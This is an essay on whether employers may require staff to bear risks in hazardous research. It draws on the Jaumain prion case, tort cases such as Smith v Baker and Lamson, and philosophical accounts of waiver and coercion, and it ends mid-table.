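# Whether employees may be required to bear risks in hazardous research, and the role of consent

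## Dangerous research work and the questions it raises

Some research endangers the people who carry it out. Technicians handle infectious tissue, physicists work close to radioactive material, and people who test the safety of AI systems may spend their days reading violent or abusive text. Employers can usually reduce these dangers but seldom eliminate them. This raises the ethical questions of what an employer may ask of its staff when some danger remains, and how much it matters that they agreed.

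### The death of Émilie Jaumain

On 31 May 2010, Émilie Jaumain, a 24-year-old technician at a public laboratory in Jouy-en-Josas, outside Paris, was cleaning a cryostat, a machine that slices tissue at very low temperatures. She had been using it to cut the brains of mice that carried prions, misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain disease. These prions were an adapted form of those that cause mad cow disease. According to Science's *France issues moratorium on prion research* (2021), her curved forceps went through two layers of latex gloves and drew blood from her left thumb. Her widower recalled that she worried at once and mentioned the accident to every doctor she saw. The first symptom, a burning pain in the neck and right shoulder, came in November 2017. By January 2019 she had hallucinations and was losing her memory. She died that June, aged 33.

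Brandel, Vlaicu and colleagues (2020), in *Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob Disease Diagnosed 7.5 Years after Occupational Exposure*, identified the illness as the human form of mad cow disease, which is untreatable and always fatal. They noted that the long silent period resembled that of patients who caught the disease from a blood transfusion. Jaumain could also have caught it from contaminated beef, since she was born around the start of the cattle epidemic, but her doctors thought this very unlikely. The government's first inspection report, however, found that the origin of the infection could not be definitively established, according to a passage quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin.

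Then a second worker fell ill, a retired technician from a prion laboratory in Toulouse. Denouel, Brandel and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective 25-year surveillance of prion diseases in France, 1992 to 2016*, still did not formally rule out food as the source of Jaumain's infection, but they considered that the new case supported the occupational explanation. The laboratory is far more likely than food to be the source. The institute that ran both teams, now called INRAE, had acknowledged a probable link in Jaumain's case by mid-2021.

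Fault is harder to settle. Jaumain's family alleged in a criminal complaint, summarised in Live Science's *Lab tech develops fatal brain condition after accident*, that she had no training in the risk, that she wore latex gloves when she needed cut-resistant ones, and that about twenty minutes passed before anyone decontaminated the wound. But the French Ministry of Agriculture stressed in *Publication du rapport conjoint des corps d'inspection* (2020) that the prion laboratories complied with the regulations. Both accounts could be true if the regulations required too little. After her diagnosis, many French laboratories introduced disposable plastic scalpels and cut-resistant gloves, which are ordinary, inexpensive equipment. No court had resolved the matter by May 2025, when the member of parliament Loïc Prud'homme wrote in a question to the government, *Sécurité des personnels exposés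 aux prions dans les laboratoires de l'INRAE*, that a criminal investigation for involuntary homicide was still under way.

### Kinds of hazard

Infection, the hazard that killed Jaumain, is hard to judge in advance because the harm may stay hidden for years and may spread to other people. Other research hazards are different.

Radiation can kill quickly. At Los Alamos in May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two halves of a beryllium shell around a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, causing a burst of radiation, and he died nine days later. Seven other people were in the room. But instruments can measure radiation, so an employer can track each worker's dose and stop their exposure at a limit. Prion laboratories had no comparable system, and several people suggested radiation protection as a model to the government inspectors who examined the Toulouse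 case.

Protective equipment is often the weak point in work with chemicals. Karen Wetterhahn, a chemist at Dartmouth College, spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her gloved hand in August 1996. The compound went through her latex glove within seconds, and she died of mercury poisoning the following June. She had taken the precautions that chemists then thought adequate.

Psychological injury can occur without an accident. For a research assistant who spends months transcribing interviews with torture survivors, the hazard is part of the planned work. Since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has included repeated exposure at work to details of traumatic events among the possible causes of post-traumatic stress disorder.

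Finally, the work can expose a person to prosecution, or to threats and harassment at home. In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer at the Russian company ElcomSoft, after he gave a conference talk in Las Vegas on weaknesses in the copy protection of electronic books. He was jailed, though prosecutors later dropped the charges against him and a jury acquitted the company.

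### Offering, requiring and owing

Arguments about cases like these tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether an employer may offer a dangerous task, whether it may require the task, and whether the employee has a duty to do it.

Whether an employer may offer a hazardous task depends mostly on the task itself, including how large the risk is, what good the work will do, and whether a safer method would serve. The Jaumain family's complaint is largely about the conditions of the task. If the training and gloves were as poor as the family alleges, the complaint would hold even if everyone in the laboratory had eagerly volunteered.

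An employer who requires a task attaches a penalty to refusing it, whether that is dismissal or something less obvious, such as a lost promotion. Even when it is acceptable to offer dangerous work, it may be wrong to require it. A public health institute can invite its virologists to join a field team in an Ebola outbreak, for example, but it should not dismiss those who decline. Pressure can also build up without an order. *Deuxième mission d'expertise de la sécurité dans les laboratoires de recherche* (Chabanet, Kallenbach and Villarroya-Girard, 2022), the inspectors' report on the Toulouse laboratory, records consistent testimony that the pace of work there was intense. A very small circle around the team leader decided both what research to do and how safely to do it, which the inspectors thought was liable to create a conflict of interest. Accounts differ on how the scientists in charge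 treated staff who raised safety concerns, but several former team members gave this treatment as a reason for leaving. Some of the pressure may have come from higher up. Prud'homme attributes part of the risk-taking in prion research to governments that wanted answers for both economic and public health reasons.

An employee has a duty to do a task if refusing would be wrong, but the employer may have no right to enforce that duty. For example, the only specialist in a country who can identify a new pathogen may owe it to the public to go into the laboratory, yet it could still be wrong to dismiss her for refusing. Conversely, a company may be entitled to move a technician who declines dangerous work to another post, even if the technician did nothing wrong.

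The answer to one of these questions only partly limits the answers to the others. If a task is too dangerous to offer, the employer may not require it either, and it is hard to see how staff could owe it to their employer. But an employer who may offer a task may not necessarily require it, and staff may have no duty to do it. "She knew the risks when she took the job" is relevant to whether the employer wronged her by exposing her to them, but people use it as though it also showed that she could not later refuse. People also treat "Nobody should lose a career over this" as a reason to stop the work, when it is an objection to penalties.

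### An invented case

Real cases make it hard to keep these questions apart, because so many of the facts are missing. Nobody knows how great a risk Jaumain was taking when she picked up the forceps. *Science* reports that government inspectors counted at least 17 accidents over a decade among the hundred or so people working with prions in France, and that five of these people had stabbed or cut themselves with contaminated instruments. If the size of the workforce was steady, that is roughly one such injury for every 200 person-years of work. How often an injury leads to disease is unknown, and Prud'homme complained in 2025 that the count of people exposed was still incomplete. Information is lacking outside France too. In a 2023 survey of 31 official laboratories for prion diseases, only 19 reported having done a biosafety risk assessment (Begovoeva, Nonno and colleagues, 2026, *State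 of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories*).

Suppose an organisation plans a year-long hazardous test that needs ten employees, each of whom will face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious, lasting illness. The organisation has good reason to expect that the results will protect the public. Anyone may decline, but whoever does will probably lose a promotion.

The risk is different for the employee and for the organisation. Each employee has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling ill, but if the ten risks are independent, the chance that at least one member of the team falls ill is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or just under 1 per cent. An organisation that ran a hundred such tests with new staff each time should expect one ill employee on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 per cent. If the danger were instead a single leak that would sicken everybody, the chance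 of any illness in one test would be 0.1 per cent, but all ten would fall ill at once. The expected number of illnesses per test is 0.01 in both cases.

Every feature of the case can be varied, including the size of the risk, the consequences of refusing, how much the public gains and whether people outside the team are also in danger.

### Rights, waivers and limits

Each of the ten employees begins with a claim-right against the organisation. A claim-right is a right that someone else do or not do something to you, such as the right not to be endangered. It always comes with a corresponding duty, which here falls on the organisation.

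People can waive a claim-right, which means giving it up by choice. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the claim against being cut, so the surgeon does not wrong the patient by cutting. Consent to a risk is a narrower waiver. An employee who joins the test waives the claim against being exposed to a stated chance of illness, here 1 in 1,000, which may be different from agreeing to the illness itself.

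Many laboratory workers have not been told how likely their work was to harm them. In Toulouse, many staff told Chabanet and colleagues that nobody had explained their tasks or put them in context, and that in retrospect they felt things had been hidden from them. The French authorities later had to consider whether to trace former staff and tell them about their past exposure. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the national ethics committee advised against it, arguing that the news would cause anxiety out of proportion to the risk when doctors had no treatment to offer. The committee said that anyone who asked should be able to get the information. Whether or not that advice was right, workers cannot consent to a risk they learn about only after they have been exposed.

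A person can also lose a claim without waiving it. Someone who attacks a stranger loses the right not to be hurt in the stranger's defence, whether or not the attacker agrees. This is liability to harm, a central concept in the ethics of war that has little to do with a company's legal liability to pay damages. The ten employees have attacked nobody, so they have not lost their claims in this way. The organisation can expose them to danger without wronging them only if they waive their claims, or if the good at stake is important enough to override claims they still hold.

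Proportionality requires that the harm an act risks not be excessive relative to the good it is expected to do. Necessity requires that no less harmful way of achieving the same good be reasonably available. A small risk of illness is easily proportionate in research that might save thousands of lives, but the research fails the necessity requirement if better gloves would have removed most of the risk. The Toulouse technician handled nearly 67,500 samples between 2004 and 2015 and never wore cut-resistant gloves, which the laboratory considered too cumbersome until late 2020. Sometimes a laboratory can replace the dangerous material altogether. The neuropathologist Adriano Aguzzi told Science that his group in Zurich does its research only on mouse-adapted sheep prions, which nobody has ever shown to infect humans. This substitution would not work for every experiment, because some questions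 concern the human or cattle disease itself.

The last term, bystander, means someone put at risk by an activity without taking part in it or agreeing to the risk. The invented case has no bystanders so far, which makes it simpler than much real research. Employees can waive only their own claims, and an infected laboratory worker may feel well for years while able to infect others. In Britain, patients caught variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease from the blood of donors who carried it without symptoms.

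## What consent to a risk permits

Suppose that one of the ten employees in the invented case, a microbiologist, agrees to join the test. Her consent leaves her risk of serious illness at 1 in 1,000, but the organisation would no longer wrong her by exposing her to it. How far that change extends depends on exactly what she has given up by consenting.

### How the waiver works

In the 1910s, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished having a claim from having the power to change it. The microbiologist has both, and when she consents, she uses her power to cancel the organisation's duty not to expose her to this danger. Her consent gives the organisation only permission to expose her. It does not give the organisation a reason to run the test, and she has not necessarily promised to see the test through.

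Only the employee can waive her claim against being exposed to the risk. Her manager cannot waive it for her, and neither can her colleagues, even if nine out of ten vote to go ahead. Public risks may be different. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Standards of Risk in War and Civil Life*, describes the view that citizens who take part in a fair democratic procedure consent to its outcome, such as the building of a nuclear power plant. He concedes that social injustice casts doubt on this view even in advanced democracies. Few employers run any such procedure.

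Her permission also covers only the organisation she gave it to and the risk she agreed to. If a contractor takes over the laboratory, it has to ask her again. If the organisation switches to a material twice as dangerous, her earlier agreement does not cover it. She keeps her other claims, including claims to working equipment, prompt treatment and information about any danger discovered during the year.

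Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. Some think it is a mental decision to let another person act, while others think it has to be communicated. In practice, an employer has to go by what people say and do. Payne (1957), in *Assumption of Risk and Negligence*, argued for a similar approach in law, where the crucial question should be whether the defendant reasonably believed that the injured person consented, rather than whether the person really did. This seems right as a test of blame, but not as a test of whether someone has given up a right. If the microbiologist nodded in a meeting because she misheard the question, she has given up no right, however reasonable the organisation's mistake. This is a good reason to ask people one at a time and in writing.

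### Competence

Consent is valid only if the person is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. English law has much the same conditions. According to Celebar's *Consent (Voluntary Assumption of Risk)*, an employer or other defendant who relies on consent must prove that the injured person had the capacity to consent, fully knew the nature and extent of the risk, and voluntarily agreed to run it. Voluntariness is the hardest condition to judge when an employee would lose a promotion by refusing.

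Competence is the ability to make the decision at hand. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that adults have it unless there is evidence that they cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or communicate a choice. The ten employees would easily meet this standard on a normal day. Doubts at work more often arise from a temporary condition, such as the exhaustion of a technician who agrees to one more procedure at the end of an eighteen-hour shift. Age also matters, because an international labour convention of 1973 sets 18 as the normal minimum for hazardous work. A keen 17-year-old apprentice should therefore not be on the team.

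Courts have sometimes found "consent" where no competent person had given it. Payne cites a 1951 case in which a puck hit a six-year-old boy whose father had taken him to an ice hockey match. The Court of Appeal deemed the boy to have consented to that risk. A six-year-old cannot waive a claim for such an injury, so the ruling makes more sense as a judgement that the arena had taken reasonable care.

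### Information

The microbiologist needs to know what illness she might get, how likely it is, how long it could stay hidden, which safeguards the organisation will use and who will pay if she falls ill. She also has to understand this information. A chance of 1 in 1,000, for example, is more than 200 times the average British worker's yearly chance of dying in an accident at work, though it may sound tiny.

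The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argued in the 1980s that employees have a right to information about the risks of their work. They started from medicine, where doctors must tell patients about the risks of a treatment because patients are entitled to decide what happens to their own bodies. Workers have the same interest in deciding, but employers had no comparable tradition of disclosure. Compensation schemes had developed around sudden accidents, and they paid workers after an injury without requiring anyone to warn them beforehand. These schemes were poorly suited to diseases that take decades to appear, because workers cannot learn about those dangers by watching their colleagues. The employer often has the information or is best placed to get it.

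Faden and Beauchamp proposed a compromise on how much employers should disclose. The employer should tell everyone whatever a reasonable person would find relevant to the decision, and then ask each worker about any special concerns. Someone planning a pregnancy, for example, may need facts that would not matter to the rest of the team. They also defended a right to refuse hazardous work, since information is of little use to people who cannot act on it.

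The case for disclosing risks is stronger for employees than for patients, because an employer is the other party to a bargain, whereas a doctor is supposed to act for the patient's benefit. A patient can at least hope that the doctor has weighed the risks on the patient's behalf, and an employee has less reason to assume this of an employer. The microbiologist also still has a decision to make, so the worry that information causes needless alarm applies less here than it did to the former prion workers, whose exposure was already over when the French ethics committee raised it.

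In the United States, a federal rule adopted in 1983 requires employers to label hazardous chemicals and train the staff who work with them. It does not cover biological hazards.

### When nobody knows the odds

In practice, organisations often cannot state a figure like 1 in 1,000. Suppose that 30 people have done similar work and none has fallen ill. If the true risk were as high as 1 in 10, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no cases (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To be about as confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the organisation would need roughly 3,000 people without a single case. Recent exposures would provide little evidence of safety if the disease takes as long to appear as Émilie Jaumain's did.

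Informed consent may be possible even when nobody can state the chance of harm. The world's leading expert on a new pathogen may understand better than anybody how little is known about it, yet requiring a stated chance would stop even her from volunteering to study it. The argument for that requirement is that nobody can waive a claim against a stated chance of harm if nobody can state the chance. An English judge, Cyril Asquith, raised a related doubt in *Dann v Hamilton* (1939), where he questioned whether anyone could consent in advance to another person's negligence, since the full extent of the risk could not yet be known.

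It seems better to say that people can consent to the uncertainty itself. The organisation can tell the microbiologist that the odds are unknown, what the worst plausible outcome is, how thin the evidence is and what would make it stop the test. By consenting, she waives her claim against exposure to a poorly understood hazard under those conditions. Her consent lapses once the organisation learns something important about the hazard, and it then has to tell her and ask again. The organisation also has to try to find out the odds before it can call them unknown.

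### How courts separated knowledge from consent

Suppose another of the ten employees attends the safety briefing, understands all of it and asks to be left out. Her manager puts her on the rota anyway, and she turns up. She knows about the risk, but has she agreed to it?

When injured workers sued in the nineteenth century, employers relied on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong." In an English case of 1877, a train hit a contractor's workman in a dark tunnel. The jury found the railway company negligent for taking no precautions, but the workman lost on appeal because he had kept working there fully aware of the danger.

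Ten years later, in *Thomas v Quartermaine*, a brewery worker lost his claim against his employer after falling into an unfenced vat of scalding liquid. He had been pulling at a board stuck under a boiling vat, and he fell backwards when it suddenly came loose. Lord Justice Bowen pointed out that the maxim applies to people who are willing to take a risk, not to people who merely know about it. *Employer’s duty to his workman injured at work* quotes the judgment: "Knowledge is not a conclusive defence in itself." But he thought the defence was complete when the only inference the circumstances allowed was that the worker had taken the risk voluntarily.

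The distinction helped a worker in *Smith v Baker & Sons*, which reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1891. Smith's job was to hold a drill in place while two other men took turns hitting it with a hammer. Next to them, another team loaded stones into a steam crane that swung over him. He knew this was dangerous. A stone fell from the crane and struck him on the head. The jury found for Smith, but the Court of Appeal held that he had willingly accepted the risk. The House of Lords reversed that decision, with Lord Bramwell dissenting.

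Lord Watson thought the main question was whether Smith had agreed that, if an injury came, the risk would be his and not his employer's, rather than whether he had rashly exposed himself to injury. A worker cannot agree to this without knowing of the danger, but Watson denied that staying at work with that knowledge always implies agreement. In *Employers' Liability*, a New Zealand ruling on an accident in 1909, McArthur quotes two of the other judges. Lord Halsbury said the jury must be able to find that the worker "consented to the particular thing being done which would involve the risk", and agreed to take the risk upon himself. Lord Herschell refused to let an employer use the maxim to escape liability for a danger that its own negligence had created or increased.

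Nine years later, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts reached the opposite result in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co*, in an opinion by Holmes (1900). Lamson had painted hatchets for the company for many years, working in front of the rack where they dried. About a year before the accident, the company installed new racks. Holmes was willing to assume that they were dangerous, because vibration from nearby machinery could shake the hatchets off their pegs. Lamson complained to the superintendent, who told him in substance to use the racks or leave. He kept working there, and a hatchet later fell on him.

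Holmes ruled against Lamson. He wrote that Lamson "appreciated the danger more than any one else" and, after the company told him he could go, "stayed and took the risk". To Holmes, it made no difference that Lamson stayed partly for fear of losing his job. Holmes also noted that the danger came from the permanent state of the racks and not from a careless act by workers in another part of the business. This distinguishes the case from Smith's, where the danger depended on how careful the crane crew was each day. But it does not reconcile the two decisions, because Herschell's principle covers any danger that the employer's negligence creates, and Holmes assumed that the racks "were not proper".

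The judges disagreed about whether staying at work amounts to consent. The House of Lords had the better view, that staying is not enough by itself. Holmes thought Lamson accepted the superintendent's terms by remaining, just as a customer who complains about a price but pays it has still bought the goods. That argument depends on the company having been free to set those terms. If Lamson already had a claim to reasonably safe racks, the company could not cancel it by announcing that it would not honour it, and when he complained he was asserting the claim rather than waiving it. Similarly, the employee who asked to be left out of the test has not consented just by turning up.

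Judges came to apply the distinction, as McArthur did in his own case. A man building a wharf in Wellington noticed that the handle of a winch would not come off. He tried to remove it but was called away to another job, and when he walked back past the winch, the handle flew round, breaking his nose and crushing the sinews of his foot. McArthur held that the man had not accepted the risk, since he had been trying to get rid of it. According to the textbook *Salmond on Torts*, in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, knowing of a danger may be evidence that a person agreed to run the risk, but it is no more than that.

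### Agreeing to a risk and agreeing to the harm

If the microbiologist falls ill, the organisation can say that she agreed to the risk, but not that she agreed to be ill. Gardner, in *Rethinking Risk-Taking* (2023), illustrates the difference with *Morris v Murray*, an English case about a passenger who went flying with a drunken pilot and was injured. The Court of Appeal held that the passenger had accepted the risk of the pilot's negligence. But Gardner observes that if the pilot had asked for permission to injure him by crashing the aircraft, the passenger would probably have refused.

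The organisation did not necessarily wrong the microbiologist. If it described the risk honestly and took proper care, she waived her claim not to be exposed, and her illness does not undo that waiver. She may still have a claim to be looked after. Lord Watson's question was about who should bear the loss, which is separate from whether the exposure was permissible. Someone can consent to being exposed without agreeing to pay the bills if she falls ill, so an organisation that wants her to agree to both has to ask her about both.

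Consent may also affect how much a harm counts in deciding whether an activity is worth its risks. Bazargan-Forward compares two policies. One will probably cause 100 deaths among people who consented to the risk and expected to benefit from it. The other would cut the deaths to 75 but shift the risk to people who neither consent nor expect to benefit. He thinks the policy with 100 deaths is arguably preferable, which implies that each of those deaths counts for less than three-quarters of a death in the other group. He concludes from this that harms from consented risks should be partly discounted.

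However, the example changes two things at once, so it cannot show how much of the discount is due to consent alone. The ten employees consent, but they may gain little from the test themselves, which weakens the case for discounting their illnesses. However large the discount, the organisation would still have to use a safer method if it had one.

### The job, the task and changing one's mind

The microbiologist may have signed a contract years ago that mentions laboratory hazards, and signing it might count as consent to the test. An employer could hardly function if it needed fresh consent for every task. Firefighters, for example, do not sign a form before each fire. People who take a dangerous job seem to accept its normal dangers. In *Bellambi Coal v Murray* (1909), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that a worker had voluntarily incurred a risk that was inherent in his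 occupation, obvious to someone with his knowledge, and not increased by any breach of duty by his employers.

The same reasoning limits what a general agreement covers. According to Payne, English courts before *Smith v Baker* treated a worker who knowingly faced a danger without complaint as having consented to it. By 1944 they had made clear that they would never treat a worker as having consented to risks beyond those ordinarily incidental to the job. If the microbiologist's usual work carries a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of serious illness, the new test is a hundred times as dangerous. Nobody could reasonably read her old contract as agreement to that, so the organisation needs her specific consent.

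Suppose she joins and wants to leave after four months. Consent is a permission, and people can normally withdraw it for the future. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, she has already faced about a 1 in 3,000 chance of illness, and leaving spares her the remaining 1 in 1,500. If nearly all the danger came from one procedure in the first week, withdrawing would protect her very little, and the organisation should have told her so at the start.

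If an employee withdraws her consent, that does not make her earlier exposure wrong. She may still need to seal a container or hand over to a colleague before she leaves, so that nobody else gets hurt. If she promised to finish the work, leaving could let the team down, and she might owe them help finding a replacement. But a promise to finish is different from a continuing waiver, and breaking it would not entitle the organisation to expose her against her will.

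### What people would have accepted

Some philosophers justify a risk by asking whether each person could reasonably have accepted it before knowing who would be harmed, rather than whether anyone actually agreed to it. The idea comes from contractualism, the view that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For example, a mass vaccination programme might kill a few people through rare side effects, but if it greatly improves everyone's chances of survival, each person has good reason to accept it beforehand.

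The main objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If I would have sold you a painting yesterday for a fair price, you still may not take it today and leave the money. Likewise, the organisation cannot enrol the microbiologist because a sensible person in her position would have volunteered.

Contractualists can reply that they are asking whether a risk can be justified to each person who bears it, not whether anyone waived a claim. That question is useful when nobody can ask everyone for consent, as with traffic or air pollution. The reply is good, but it leaves little room for hypothetical consent in a team of ten, where everyone can be asked. Bazargan-Forward argues that respecting people's autonomy requires seeking their consent where possible, even for risks they would be rational to accept.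 But he thinks benefits still matter when consent is missing. If we had to override either one person's wish to smoke or another's wish to exercise, it would make sense to stop the smoker. Imposing a beneficial risk on someone without consent is therefore wrong, but less wrong than imposing a harmful one.

The hypothetical question can still help check the answers people give. Suppose the test will lower everyone's yearly chance of a fatal infection by one in a million. The microbiologist's own benefit is tiny compared with the 1 in 1,000 risk she takes, so she would need another reason to accept, such as extra pay or a wish to help. If all ten staff have agreed to something they had strong reason to refuse, the organisation should ask what they were afraid of. It should not count the lost promotion as a reason to accept, because an employer could then make any task "reasonable" to accept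 by raising the penalty for declining.

### What consent cannot excuse

Lord Herschell said in *Smith v Baker*, in a passage Alexi quotes, that an employer's contractual duties include running the work so as "not to subject those employed by him to unnecessary risk". Suppose half of the microbiologist's 1 in 1,000 risk comes from a worn seal that the organisation could replace cheaply. The figure on her consent form is accurate, but her agreement to the danger of the test did not cover the added danger from the worn seal.

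The organisation might tell the microbiologist about the seal, and she might agree to the risk anyway. English courts have sometimes let people accept the risk of another person's negligence, as in *Morris v Murray*, but there are good reasons to be stricter with employers. An organisation that could skip repairs by getting a signature would have an incentive to do so. The seal also protects everyone in the room, and the microbiologist cannot waive that protection for her colleagues. Gardner wants to abolish the defence of consent, partly because it clashes with British legislation that strikes down contract terms excluding liability for personal injury or death.

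Payne, by contrast, thought that consent could remove the employer's duty of care itself, since a risk that someone freely accepts with full knowledge is hardly unreasonable to create. But this theory would seldom have protected a careless employer from liability. Payne reported that whenever the courts had found an employer or other defendant negligent, they had also held that the injured person did not consent to the risk.

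Safety legislation limits consent further. When an employer breaks a safety duty of its own, English courts have generally not allowed it to rely on the worker's consent. A laboratory that exceeds the legal limit on a technician's radiation dose cannot defend itself with a consent form she signed. The outcome was different in *ICI v Shatwell* (1964), where two brothers who worked as shotfirers, setting off explosives, tested a detonator without taking shelter. They did not wait for a colleague to bring wires that would have let them test it from a safe distance. It exploded and injured both, and one brother sued the company for the other's part in the accident. The House of Lords held that his consent was a complete defence. According to Casemine's summary of the case, the statutory duty fell directly on the shotfirers and not on the company.

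## Whether consent is voluntary when refusal costs a career

The microbiologist is competent, knows everything the organisation knows about the test, and signs the form. She later tells a friend that she would have declined if it had not meant losing a promotion. Her consent meets the conditions of competence and information, but it may not have been voluntary.

The amount of pressure on an employee who would lose her career by refusing cannot by itself show whether her consent is voluntary. A patient who agrees to surgery because he will otherwise die is under far more pressure, and he still gives the surgeon permission to operate. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint does not give the robber permission to keep it. Philosophers have therefore asked which kinds of pressure make consent invalid. Alan Wertheimer concentrated on what one person threatens to do to another, while Serena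 Olsaretti concentrates on what other options the consenting person has.

### Threats and baselines

Threats and offers have the same structure. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes survival conditional on payment, and so does a company that sells a life-saving medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, philosophers usually tell them apart by comparing what happens if the person refuses with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. People can normally keep their wallets without getting shot, so refusing would leave the robber's victim worse off than the baseline. A customer who turns down the medicine is no worse off than if the company had never offered it.

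The baseline could be what usually happens or what ought to happen. Robert Nozick showed in 1969 that the two can come apart. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with a usual day, this is an offer. But the owner ought not to beat him at all, and compared with that, it is a threat. Wertheimer, in his book *Coercion* (1987), used the moral baseline. His account has three premises:

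1. If someone obtains consent by coercion, the consent does not release them from any duty.
2. A proposal can coerce only if it is a threat, which means that the proposer will make the other person worse off than she ought to be if she refuses.
3. A threat coerces only if it leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in.

The microbiologist's consent is therefore void only if the organisation threatened to take away something she was entitled to and could not reasonably have given up. If the organisation has passed over refusers for twenty years, she can predict that it will pass over her too, but its consistency does not make this fair or reduce what she is entitled to.

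Two cases in Dougherty's *Why does duress undermine consent?* (2019) support the moral baseline. In the first, a customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. She gives in both times, but her consent is valid only in the first case, because the customer has a right to go elsewhere but no right to spread lies.

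Dougherty disagrees with Wertheimer about how serious a threat has to be to invalidate consent. Dougherty thinks consent is normally void whenever someone gives it only because of a penalty they can legitimately complain about, however small. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, takes the more usual view that a weak threat leaves consent intact. If a robber threatened only to mock her victim, it would be strange for the victim to claim that she had forced him to hand over his money.

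Dougherty's view seems the better one where employers are concerned. Suppose the organisation threatens to withhold $200 in expenses that it already owes the microbiologist, and she joins because of the threat. She was unwise to give in, but the organisation got her agreement by threatening to wrong her, so it should not be able to rely on that agreement. The size of a threat is still evidence of whether it was the reason someone joined. Hardly anyone would take a 1 in 1,000 risk of serious illness to avoid losing $200, so a person who joined after such a threat probably had other reasons.

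### Acceptable alternatives

Olsaretti developed her account as a criticism of libertarians, who think that an unregulated market respects everyone's choices. One of her main examples is a worker who takes a hazardous job at low pay because the alternative is starvation. If nobody has threatened this worker, then nobody has coerced him on Wertheimer's account. Olsaretti argues that his choice is still not voluntary. Her reasoning, which Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reconstructs in detail, also has three main premises:

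1. People are responsible for the costs of a choice only if they made it voluntarily.
2. A choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable.
3. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, such as whether she could still meet her basic needs.

Under the third premise, people cannot escape responsibility by having expensive tastes. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, imagines a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink but still chooses it voluntarily. A mistake about the facts, however, can make a choice involuntary. If the microbiologist joins because she wrongly believes that refusing will leave her homeless, her choice is not voluntary. An organisation that does not plan to penalise refusal therefore needs to tell its staff.

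The word "because" in the second premise also matters. Olsaretti describes Daisy, who lives in a desert city and wants to leave but would die on the journey, and Wendy, who lives in a fenced city she cannot leave but likes it there and would stay anyway. Wendy stays voluntarily and Daisy does not, although nobody is preventing Daisy from leaving. Similarly, an employee who would have joined the test out of curiosity joins voluntarily, even if refusing would have ruined her.

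Colburn argues that only serious harm can make an alternative unacceptable. An option does not become unacceptable just because another is much more attractive. Nor, in his view, do moral reasons make an option unacceptable. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning may think he has no acceptable alternative to jumping in, but it would be odd to say that he did not rescue the baby voluntarily. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, her reply to Colburn, Olsaretti maintained that the moral character of the options can affect whether a choice is voluntary. The disagreement matters for dangerous research, since a virologist may join an outbreak team because she thinks it would be wrong to stay at home. Colburn seems right that she joins voluntarily, because a choice she makes on her conscience is fully her own.

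### Circumstances and other people's threats

Bornschein points out that if bad alternatives made consent void, contracts between very poor people would become unenforceable, which would make it harder for them to escape poverty. Wertheimer made a similar argument in 2012, which Kiener and Patterson quote and endorse in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (2026). People hope never to have cancer or be close to starvation, but if it happens, they want to be able to authorise chemotherapy or accept an unattractive job. Taking away their power to consent would only make things worse. American courts likewise don't treat a shortage of money alone as economic duress. Someone who wants to escape a contract on that ground has to show that the other party made an improper threat or otherwise acted improperly, and that this left no reasonable alternative.

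This is a strong objection to using Olsaretti's test to decide whether someone has given permission, but a weaker one to using it to decide who should bear the burdens of a choice, which is the use she emphasises in her reply to Colburn. The starving worker may have given his employer permission to expose him to danger, yet it may be unfair to leave him with the medical bills. Lord Watson drew a similar line in *Smith v Baker*.

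Employers are sometimes responsible for the circumstances that make people accept an offer. The philosopher David Zimmerman described a destitute person on an island who is offered work for very little pay. If the employer has been stopping people from building boats to leave, Zimmerman considered the offer coercive, because the worker could have done better without the employer's interference. An employer could do something similar by barring its scientists from working for any competitor and then offering them a dangerous test when they have nowhere else to work.

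The threat may also come from a third party. Suppose one of the ten employees is also a doctoral student, and her university supervisor threatens to write a dishonestly bad reference unless she joins the test. Millum argues that her consent is void even though the organisation has threatened nobody, because the supervisor has taken control of a decision that belonged to her. If the organisation knows about the threat, it may proceed only if she and the organisation would reasonably decide on this together, each taking the other's interests as seriously as their own. They could probably find a better option, such as telling the supervisor that the team is full.

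Sometimes the person receiving invalid consent has no better option than to act on it. In one of Millum's examples, someone threatens to beat a woman up unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist cannot otherwise prevent the beating, and she would rather have the tattoo, so he may go ahead even though her consent is invalid. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent in such cases is valid as long as the person receiving it offers every option they have a duty to offer and none that they have a duty to withhold. The two views may lead to the same conduct in the student's case, because an organisation that can protect her so easily probably has a duty to do so.

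If the microbiologist's manager threatens her without authority, the organisation cannot blame the manager and still rely on her consent. A line manager is not a third party in this sense, because the organisation can withdraw the threat.

### Four versions of the test

The invented case has so far involved a lost promotion. Changing what happens to people who refuse shows where Wertheimer and Olsaretti disagree.

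| If she refuses | Has the organisation coerced her? (Wertheimer) | Is joining voluntary? (Olsaretti) |
|---|---|---|
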